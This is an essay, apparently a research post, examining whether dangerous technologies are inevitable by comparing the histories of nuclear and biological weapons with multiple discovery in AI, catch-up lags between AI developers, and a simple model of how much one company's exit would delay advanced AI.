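Fear of a German bomb drove many scientists in the United States and Britain, who didn't know that Germany had decided against a full programme. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they sped up a dangerous technology to win a race that nobody else was running. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* adds that the American strategy was to defeat Germany first, so the government would have rejected a very expensive project that didn't help to do that. The scientists' fear was reasonable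 given what they knew. But when good evidence arrived in late 1944 that there was no German bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving the project. The project, which the mistaken belief had helped to start, continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States used the bombs on Japan.

American officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cautions that such military sprints are not always mistakes. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, most famously when they expected the Soviet Union to take longer to get the bomb than it did.

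### A world without the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Soviet programme depended on the American one in almost every way, so the test is weaker evidence of replaceability than it looks. It does not show that the world would have had the bomb by 1949 even if the Americans had never built one.

In October 1941, spies sent the British report to Moscow, where nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders still felt no urgency in 1945, even though the first American test was near. That May, Beria and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, asked for about 400 more people, including support staff.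 Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way, many of them mining uranium.

The first Soviet bomb was also a copy of an American design, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had passed to Soviet agents. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly. He adds that without an American bomb, they would not have faced the challenge of Hiroshima. The Soviet bomb is therefore not a case of multiple discovery, but it does show how fast a determined dictatorship could follow once another country had proved that the weapon worked.

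*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the wartime sprint may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American national income in its peak year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime for a weapon that might not work. A decade is plausible, but there are reasons to expect a shorter delay. Britain had already decided to build a bomb in 1941 and might have returned to the idea after the war. (It tested one in 1952, with help from scientists who had been at Los Alamos.) Soviet physicists knew that a bomb was possible, and the Cold War would have given both sides a reason to reconsider building one. Nobody can know when the first test would have come without the wartime sprint, but some time in the 1950s seems the best guess.

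A delay of that length might have mattered a great deal. Stalin died in March 1953, and *Are you really in a race?* speculates that international control of nuclear weapons would have had better prospects under his successors. Holloway doubts that Stalin would ever have given up on having his own bomb. Even if nuclear weapons were bound to come, whether they came in 1945 or 1955 could still have been very important.

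The hydrogen bomb has a similar history. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists told Beria that such a weapon was probably feasible and recommended going ahead. He did nothing until President Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would build one. Within a month Stalin had signed two decrees ordering the work. Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich later found the principle behind the most powerful bombs, and their team tested it in 1955, three years after the Americans. Holloway thinks they worked it out themselves, apparently without help from spies, but he doesn't call the discovery totally independent, because the Soviet Union was competing with the United States. The same physics led both countries to the same principle, but Soviet physicists were working on the problem in 1950 in large part because the United States had decided to build the bomb.

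### The countries that stopped

After 1945, American officials and scientists tried to predict who would get the bomb next. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects their forecasts for the Soviet Union, nearly all of which overestimated the time it would need. Groves told Congress it could take up to 20 years. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency put the most likely date at mid-1953. Groves was right about the obstacles, such as the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy, but had not allowed for how much Stalin would make his people sacrifice to overcome them.

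Forecasts of how many countries would build nuclear weapons were too high. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that several other countries could build a bomb in about five years. They named Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland. Russia, France and China eventually built one. Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland looked into it but never did, although Sweden and Switzerland were rich, technically advanced and outside any military alliance.

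The most careful count is Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017). Since the late 1930s, 31 countries are known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 started one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Maas, in his Verfassungsblog essay, counts about 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and notes that most were abandoned. The total depends on what counts as exploring or having a weapon. For example, Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) leaves Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan out of the list of nuclear powers because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons on their soil.

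Political scientists disagree about why so many countries stopped. Scott Sagan's 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* distinguishes explanations based on security, domestic politics and norms, and each fits some cases better than others:

- South Korea and Taiwan had dangerous neighbours, but they depended on American protection. The United States pressed both to stop in the 1970s, and Taiwan again in 1988.
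- Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and each might have built a bomb for fear of the other. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers, they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites.
- Sweden planned seriously for a bomb in the 1950s. The governing party split over it, the armed forces came to prefer spending the money on conventional weapons, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.
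- South Africa disarmed as the Cold War ended and the war in neighbouring Angola wound down, shortly before its white government gave up power.

Under the treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five earliest nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors into its nuclear sites. The United States and the Soviet Union promoted it together during the Cold War. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of alliances and threats, because countries that didn't want the bomb were the most willing to sign. Still, more than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, and almost all of them stopped, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. Davenport (2018) judges that efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons have succeeded more often than they have failed.

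Some countries tried to build nuclear weapons and failed. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans reports that all seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten that launched them later did, even though the later projects started with far more published science. Hymans blames bad management, especially by dictators who interfered with their scientists. Export controls probably also played a part, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

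Both sides of the argument over inevitability can use Bleek's figures. Of the 17 countries that started a nuclear weapons programme, 10 (59%) acquired weapons. But 21 of the 31 that explored the idea (68%) never acquired any, and most other countries never explored it.

These percentages describe how a weapon spread, but the inevitability claim is about whether a technology will exist, which takes only one country. Nuclear weapons already existed when Sweden and others held back after 1945, so their restraint could not prevent the technology. Several of these countries also relied on an ally's weapons. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that American protection gave South Korea a substitute for its own bomb, but this is harder to say of Sweden, Argentina or South Africa. If advanced AI followed the same pattern, most countries might forgo it and the claim that it will eventually be built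 would still be true.

There is much less evidence about whether anyone would build the first bomb, because only five governments faced that choice. Germany settled for research, Japan and the Soviet Union had small programmes, and Britain moved its effort to America. Five cases are a poor basis for a general law, but it doesn't look as if somebody was certain to build a bomb in the 1940s.

Governments have also limited the kinds of nuclear weapons they build and the number they keep. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up work on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. The number of warheads in the world passed 60,000 in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,100 by March 2024, although China is now expanding its arsenal quickly.

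### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could be at least partly uninvented. It disputes the view, often held by people who think nuclear disarmament is impossible, that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Building one requires *tacit knowledge*, which people can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, the paper argues, this knowledge would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

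The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence on how hard it is to develop nuclear weapons. Physicists at first expected the design work at Los Alamos to be easy, but the laboratory needed several thousand people, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb and top priority from Stalin, and still took slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also took longer, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. In the 1990s the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, who insisted that computer programs could not replace their judgement.

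The Soviet and British dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Gordin attributes most of the Soviet delay to the lack of uranium and the state of Soviet industry, and a country with skilled designers can still lack uranium. The American laboratories provide a better example. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the government had trouble remaking a material for its existing warheads, because it had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and almost everyone who knew it had left. The first refurbished warheads came a year late, and the government spent almost $70 million on the production problems.

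The writer Jonathan Schell argued that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make them. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a security analyst named Ford, who replies that Schell may be right but that a country can find it terribly hard to relearn what it once knew how to do. These positions are compatible because they describe different kinds of knowledge. A future government would still have the physics textbooks and would know from Hiroshima that a bomb works, which nobody knew for certain in 1941, but it would lack practice in making one.

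MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people who took short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that disarmed countries would probably need years, not weeks, to rebuild a modern arsenal, which might give other countries enough time to notice and respond. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea beyond designers' skills and argues that lasting disarmament would mean dismantling the whole system around the weapons, including the materials, the institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons.

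People can also abandon a technology that they still remember. A Common Dreams opinion piece cites Teller's proposal to dig harbours in the Arctic with hydrogen bombs. Anyone can still read about the proposal, but nobody wants to carry it out. In most of the countries that gave up weapons programmes, the government changed its mind even though the engineers had forgotten nothing important.

The need for tacit knowledge would probably offer less protection with advanced AI. A finished AI model is a computer file, so someone with a copy could keep running it after the people who trained it retired. The loss of their skills could still slow the development of better models, at least until AI systems could do that work without human experts.

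### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had pressed both arguments on the government for years.

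The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and more than 180 have joined. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

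According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union cheated at least partly because its leaders assumed that the United States was cheating too. If so, they were wrong, because Nixon had closed the American biological weapons programme. Inspections might have corrected the mistake, but the Soviet government did not want foreign inspectors on its territory either.

The United States gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept developing them, although both had thousands of nuclear warheads as a substitute. Having a good substitute therefore doesn't explain the American decision by itself. The military value of biological weapons was uncertain enough for the two governments to judge it differently, so an outside observer in 1969 could not have predicted both decisions from the size of the advantage alone.

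The Soviet breach is the worst failure of coordinated restraint in this record. It lasted about twenty years, and the countries that kept their promise did not know how far behind they had fallen. The ban still had some effect, since the American programme stayed closed and most countries never started one. But the convention still gives nobody the power to inspect, which is the weakness the Soviet Union exploited. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. The State Department has since accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, which both deny.

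## Does the history of AI itself show multiple discovery?

The Soviet atomic bomb came soon after the American one largely because the Soviet Union was following the United States. Short gaps are common in AI too. When a second team gets a similar result within a year or so, it may have worked independently, or it may have read a published paper, seen a product that showed the result was possible, or hired people from the first team.

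### Backpropagation

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training it requires knowing how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. The obvious way to find out, changing one weight at a time and running the network again, would take a million extra runs for each round of corrections in a network with a million weights.

Backpropagation calculates how much every weight affects the error by starting from the error and working backwards with the chain rule of calculus. If a small rise in a weight raises the next value three times as much, and a small rise in that value raises the error twice as much, the weight affects the error 3 × 2 = 6 times as much. Working backwards lets each step reuse the results from later steps. According to *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015),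 this typically takes two or three times as much computation as the original calculation, however many weights there are.

Engineers working on control problems had the essentials of backpropagation by the early 1960s. Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), credits the first explicit general version to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, who did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed using neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis and applied backpropagation to them in 1981. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985. The method became famous in 1986 through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

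Backpropagation is a better example of multiple discovery than most. Baydin and colleagues report that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making the discovery themselves, and that hardly anyone appreciated Werbos's work until Parker found it. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) notes that Hinton has also confirmed that many people invented the method before his paper. If the 1986 paper had never appeared, researchers would still have had Parker's and LeCun's versions.

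But backpropagation was slow to be invented and slow to catch on. The chain rule it relies on dates from the seventeenth century, and 16 years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the paper that made the method popular. One reason is that few people wanted it. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) describes how interest in neural networks fell sharply after their promoters oversold them and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer network couldn't learn some very simple rules, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks with more layers can learn this rule, and backpropagation trains them. Interest fell again later, when a rival method did better at reading handwritten digits.

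### The transformer

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that eight Google researchers published in June 2017. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a text one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. The LSTM, from 1997, was the best-known type. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added "attention", which let a translation network draw on every word of the original sentence and give more weight to the relevant ones. The transformer keeps attention and drops the running summary. It compares the words of a passage with each other directly, so a chip can process the whole passage at once during training.

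Other researchers came close to the transformer. In 2016 another Google team, including Jakob Uszkoreit, who later co-wrote the transformer paper, dropped recurrence from a small network that judged whether one sentence followed from another. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that replaced recurrence with attention and convolutions, which look at a few neighbouring words at a time. It scored 25.2 on a standard English–German test, and the transformer scored 28.4. In 1991 Schmidhuber had described a network that later turned out to be mathematically close to a simplified transformer, but nobody had built a large one.

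As far as anyone knows, the full transformer design was still a singleton. We can't know whether it would have stayed one, because after it was published, anyone who might have invented it in 2018 could read about it instead. Merton made a similar argument about Cavendish. OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, openly used Google's design.

Later designs show that the transformer isn't the only possible route. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, goes back to a running summary, in a form that chips can process efficiently. In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared the designs by training models with eight billion weights on the same data. Pure Mamba models matched transformers on many tasks but were worse at copying from the text in front of them. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests. These results count somewhat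 against the claim that AI was bound to take its present form, although both alternatives are still very large neural networks and arrived more than six years after the transformer.

The computing that the transformer saves compared with the LSTM is one indication of how far it brought AI progress forward. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and measured how much computing each needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM needed about eight times as much at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much at a higher level. Extrapolating the trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much computing as an early transformer.

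Computing budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so 352-fold growth takes about 4.2 years. Without the transformer or any substitute, AI in 2023 might therefore have been roughly four years behind. That is a large effect for one paper, but the estimate is very rough because, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. Facebook's convolutions or something like them would also probably have filled part of the gap.

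### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. It attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both published reasoning models 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, called R1 and Kimi k1.5 respectively.

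Both companies had seen OpenAI's o1, although the coincidence of dates recalls Bell and Gray. OpenAI kept its method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning, but it announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more thinking time. Its rivals therefore knew what to try and that it would be worth the money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information.

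R1 and Kimi k1.5 were more than copies, though. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared.

Everyone also gained the same prerequisite at about the same time: ordinary language models good enough to earn some reward in reinforcement learning. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes that this is partly why reinforcement learning started to work. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and succeeds on one attempt in ten, it has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer to learn from. If it succeeds on one in 10,000, the chance is about 0.2%, and it learns almost nothing.

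*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model was trained. An early version, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote badly and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, followed by more reinforcement learning, training on the model's own best answers and other material, and a final round of reinforcement learning. Moonshot and DeepSeek both reported that they did not need the elaborate search methods that many outsiders thought o1 used. If neither team knew the other's method, their agreement is a small case of multiple discovery, although both had the same hint from OpenAI.

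David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, also accused DeepSeek of copying. He said there was "substantial evidence" that it had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation, but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). Lewis Tunstall, who worked on reproducing R1, told Scientific American in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be completely sure. But he said other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's data. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought DeepSeek had built new ideas on other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

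There is no public evidence that either company got the idea by hiring people who had worked on o1. Staff moving between companies explains other resemblances much better. For example, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3, so Anthropic's early bet on large language models was not an independent discovery.

R1 and Kimi k1.5 therefore look like fast following by teams that already had most of what they needed. Without o1, somebody would probably still have released a reasoning model within a year or two, because so many laboratories were working on similar ideas, but two companies would have been much less likely to do so in January 2025.

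### The two years before GPT-4

Barnett and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example of an AI system invented soon after it became possible. They think OpenAI trained it only about two years after the necessary computing power became available.

A rough calculation supports their estimate that this computing power first existed around 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's A100 chip, launched in May 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, and developers usually get about a third of that. About 25,000 of these chips could therefore have trained GPT-4 in three months. They would have cost perhaps $300 million, or around 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2021.

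But chips that belong to thousands of different customers can't train a model together. A single organisation had to want a $300 million machine to train one, and in early 2020 there was little reason to. GPT-3, which gave organisations a reason to build bigger models, came out that May. Training it took about a seventieth as much computing as training GPT-4 later did.

The start date also depends on the methods available. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 budgets. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, that gain equals nearly a year of growth. Someone who thinks GPT-4 required this correction could even say that it took no time, because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022.

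With these reservations, the two-year gap is good evidence that a company will quickly use new computing power when it expects a large reward. There was no long wait, as there was for the flying shuttle. But this is a single example, chosen because it worked out, and backpropagation, in the same field, took much longer. The supply of chips also depended on people's choices, since Nvidia makes more when AI companies order more.

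The gap also can't show that OpenAI was replaceable, because it is the time between a prerequisite and the first success. The time to the second success is more relevant. The first rivals that most people judged comparable to GPT-4 were Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in February and March 2024. That was about a year after GPT-4's release and 18 months after OpenAI finished training it.

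Google would very likely have reached GPT-4's level without OpenAI. It already had the chips and the researchers, and in April 2022 it had announced PaLM, a model trained with about an eighth of the computation used for GPT-4. But ChatGPT's success in late 2022 alarmed Google's managers and made language models an urgent priority, so Google might have taken longer than 18 months on its own.

### Chips made for games

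In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, many of which a computer can do at the same time. Ordinary processors are bad at this, but graphics chips are good at it because they were designed to calculate many pixels at once for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

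Also in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and led much of the field to take neural networks seriously. Gamers had paid for the cards' development without having AI in mind.

For decades before that, much of the money had gone to symbolic AI, in which programmers give the machine explicit rules. Maas suggests in his Verfassungsblog essay that an early hardware lottery locked in this funding and may have delayed neural networks by decades. The American defence research agency DARPA, for example, put much of its Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s into rule-based systems, then abandoned the programme's goal of "machines that think" in the early 1990s.

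Decades is probably too long an estimate for the delay. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The fastest computer of 1985, the Cray-2, could do about 1.9 billion a second, so it would have needed around eight years at full speed. AlexNet also learned from over a million labelled photographs, which researchers had gathered from the internet. More money for neural networks in 1985 would have produced better ideas, but it could not have produced AlexNet in 1990. A delay of several years is easier to believe, because Nvidia made its graphics chips much easier to program for other purposes in 2007, when few researchers were working on neural networks.

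Small groups kept the approach going through its unpopular periods. From 2004 a Canadian research institute, CIFAR, funded a programme led by Hinton that included LeCun and Bengio. Later, OpenAI bet on scale and trained GPT-3, although Google had invented the transformer and had far more computing power. Within a year of the GPT-3 paper, Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea had announced slightly larger language models. Many organisations, then, could make such a model, but very few had been willing to go first. This kind of contingency affects when a breakthrough happens, and perhaps in which country, more than whether it happens.

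### Where the improvements come from

AI models improve because developers use more computing power and use it more efficiently. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Losing one inventor would hardly matter if thousands of small inventions produced this gain, but it could matter a lot if a few big ones did.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time. Most turned out to be worth less than a factor of two. Combining their experiments with other estimates, they could explain a gain of about 3,360 times by 2023:

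352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 comes from the change from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 from DeepMind's correction to the balance of model size and training text, and 2.6 from everything else they counted. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the transformer and DeepMind's correction together account for 88%.

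Both improvements help much more at large scale. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from greater spending on computers, which made existing ideas more valuable. A researcher with a small budget could test a very important idea and see only a modest benefit. The next advance as important as the transformer is therefore more likely to come from someone with many chips, so there are fewer potential discoverers than clever researchers.

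Better data seems to matter a lot as well. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study from September 2026, trained small models using each year's public recipe and each year's public collection of text. From 2019 to 2025, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest change in design. According to the study, newer designs may be valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that small models can't show.

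Work on data is probably easier to replace than the transformer was. Much of the text comes from public copies of the web, and developers improve it largely by filtering it in different ways and testing the results. But these tests also need chips, and Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, not on training the final model.

### How far behind the followers are

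The most recent estimates mostly compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates also roughly indicate the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI tracks the gap between open and closed models on a general index of ability and lists its other estimates on its page *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested DeepSeek's V4 model. Britain's AI Security Institute has compared models' hacking abilities, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

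| Estimate made in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | about 8 months |
| Semafor, August | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

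*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can practise for a public test, so the longer figure is probably closer to the lag on ordinary work.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was the strongest challenge to these estimates. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the best American models in one ranking of web-design tasks. But a joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models. Cloutier and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a higher overall score than Anthropic's Fable 5 but preferred Fable for their own work.

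The leading American companies are closer to each other. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 155.3. That difference is well within the index's margin of error.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, but a company may finish a model long before releasing it. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. If the leaders wait longer than the followers, the gap between their internal models is larger than the published lag.

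Catching up does seem to be getting faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into periods that each began with a new kind of model, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first model in each period. The lag was 8.5 months for o1 and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the period of AI agents. New companies can also follow. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese laboratories began building such models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many companies took only six months to approach the best open models.

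### Holding a capability and reaching it first

A short lag shows that someone else will soon match a leader's capability, but not that the follower would have reached it at nearly the same time without a leader.

Suppose a leader needs two years to develop a new ability. A rival working alone would need three, but after seeing the leader succeed, it can finish in another six months. Observers will measure a lag of six months. But without the leader, the ability would have arrived a year later, because the rival would have had nobody to follow. The lag equals this delay only if the rival learns nothing from the leader.

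AI companies that are behind can learn a lot from the leader. *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with less computing power to keep up: it can invent better methods, reproduce the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Only the first could take it past the leader, and the other two require a leader to copy. Training on outputs can be very effective. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) were enough to transfer much of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 to other models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way.

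The method has limits. When DeepSeek transferred R1's abilities to several sizes of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the largest version scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics contest and the smallest scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that training on a leader's outputs only partly makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

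Some companies that follow on one advance lead on another. Google invented the transformer, OpenAI led on scale and then on reasoning, and Anthropic led on coding agents. DeepSeek has contributed new methods that others use. These changes in the lead are better evidence that companies are replaceable than any measured lag between them, because they show that several companies can make an advance first. If one of them had closed in 2024, the others would probably have done most of its work within a year or two. But each was also learning from the rest, so a lag of a few months can't show how long advances would be delayed if all of them stopped together.

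## Would the outcome change if one developer or one country stopped?

A company considering whether to stop work on advanced AI would want to know how long its exit would delay the technology. Its lead over its nearest rival doesn't measure that delay, because the rival has been learning from it. A simple model gives a rough estimate and makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

### How much time one exit buys

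Suppose that *n* teams are trying to build advanced AI, and that each has the same chance *p* of succeeding in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the average wait in years is

1 / (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

| Teams | Yearly chance for each | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1.12 years |
| 9 | 20% | 1.16 years |
| 3 | 20% | 2.05 years |
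| 2 | 20% | 2.78 years |
| 1 | 20% | 5 years |
| 10 | 2% | 5.47 years |

The average wait grows by about two weeks if one of ten teams leaves, and by about nine months if one of three leaves. But if all ten stay and agree to safety measures that cut each team's chance to 2%, the wait rises from about 1.1 years to about 5.5, which is longer than the wait for a single team without those measures.

The model counts in whole years, so it can't give a wait of less than one year. Treating time as continuous shortens the waits but hardly changes the delays. The delay becomes 18 days if one of ten teams stops, and is still about nine months if one of three stops.

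The model's assumption that the teams are independent matters much more. If the other teams were following the one that leaves, they lose its published methods, its outputs and the knowledge that something can be done. If this halves their yearly chances to 10%, losing one of ten teams delays the discovery by about six months instead of two weeks, and losing one of three delays it by more than three years. Even without copying, losing a leader matters more than losing an average team. If the leader has a 50% yearly chance and nine others have 10% each, losing the leader delays the discovery by about five months.

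Other links between the teams would shorten the delay. When a company closes, its researchers and chips are still available to others. If they go to its nine rivals and raise each one's chance from 20% to 22%, the delay disappears.

### Who is building advanced AI in late 2026

There is no agreed list of frontier AI companies. Berkowitz counts four biggest laboratories in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), but five American companies could reasonably be included: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are somewhat further behind. Newer companies include Thinking Machines and London's Inherent Laboratories,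 both of which SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counts among the builders of frontier models.

There are therefore three to five developers in one country on a strict count, or about ten on a generous one, nearly all of them in two countries. One company's exit could plausibly delay advanced AI by a few days to several months, depending on how many of the others could develop it.

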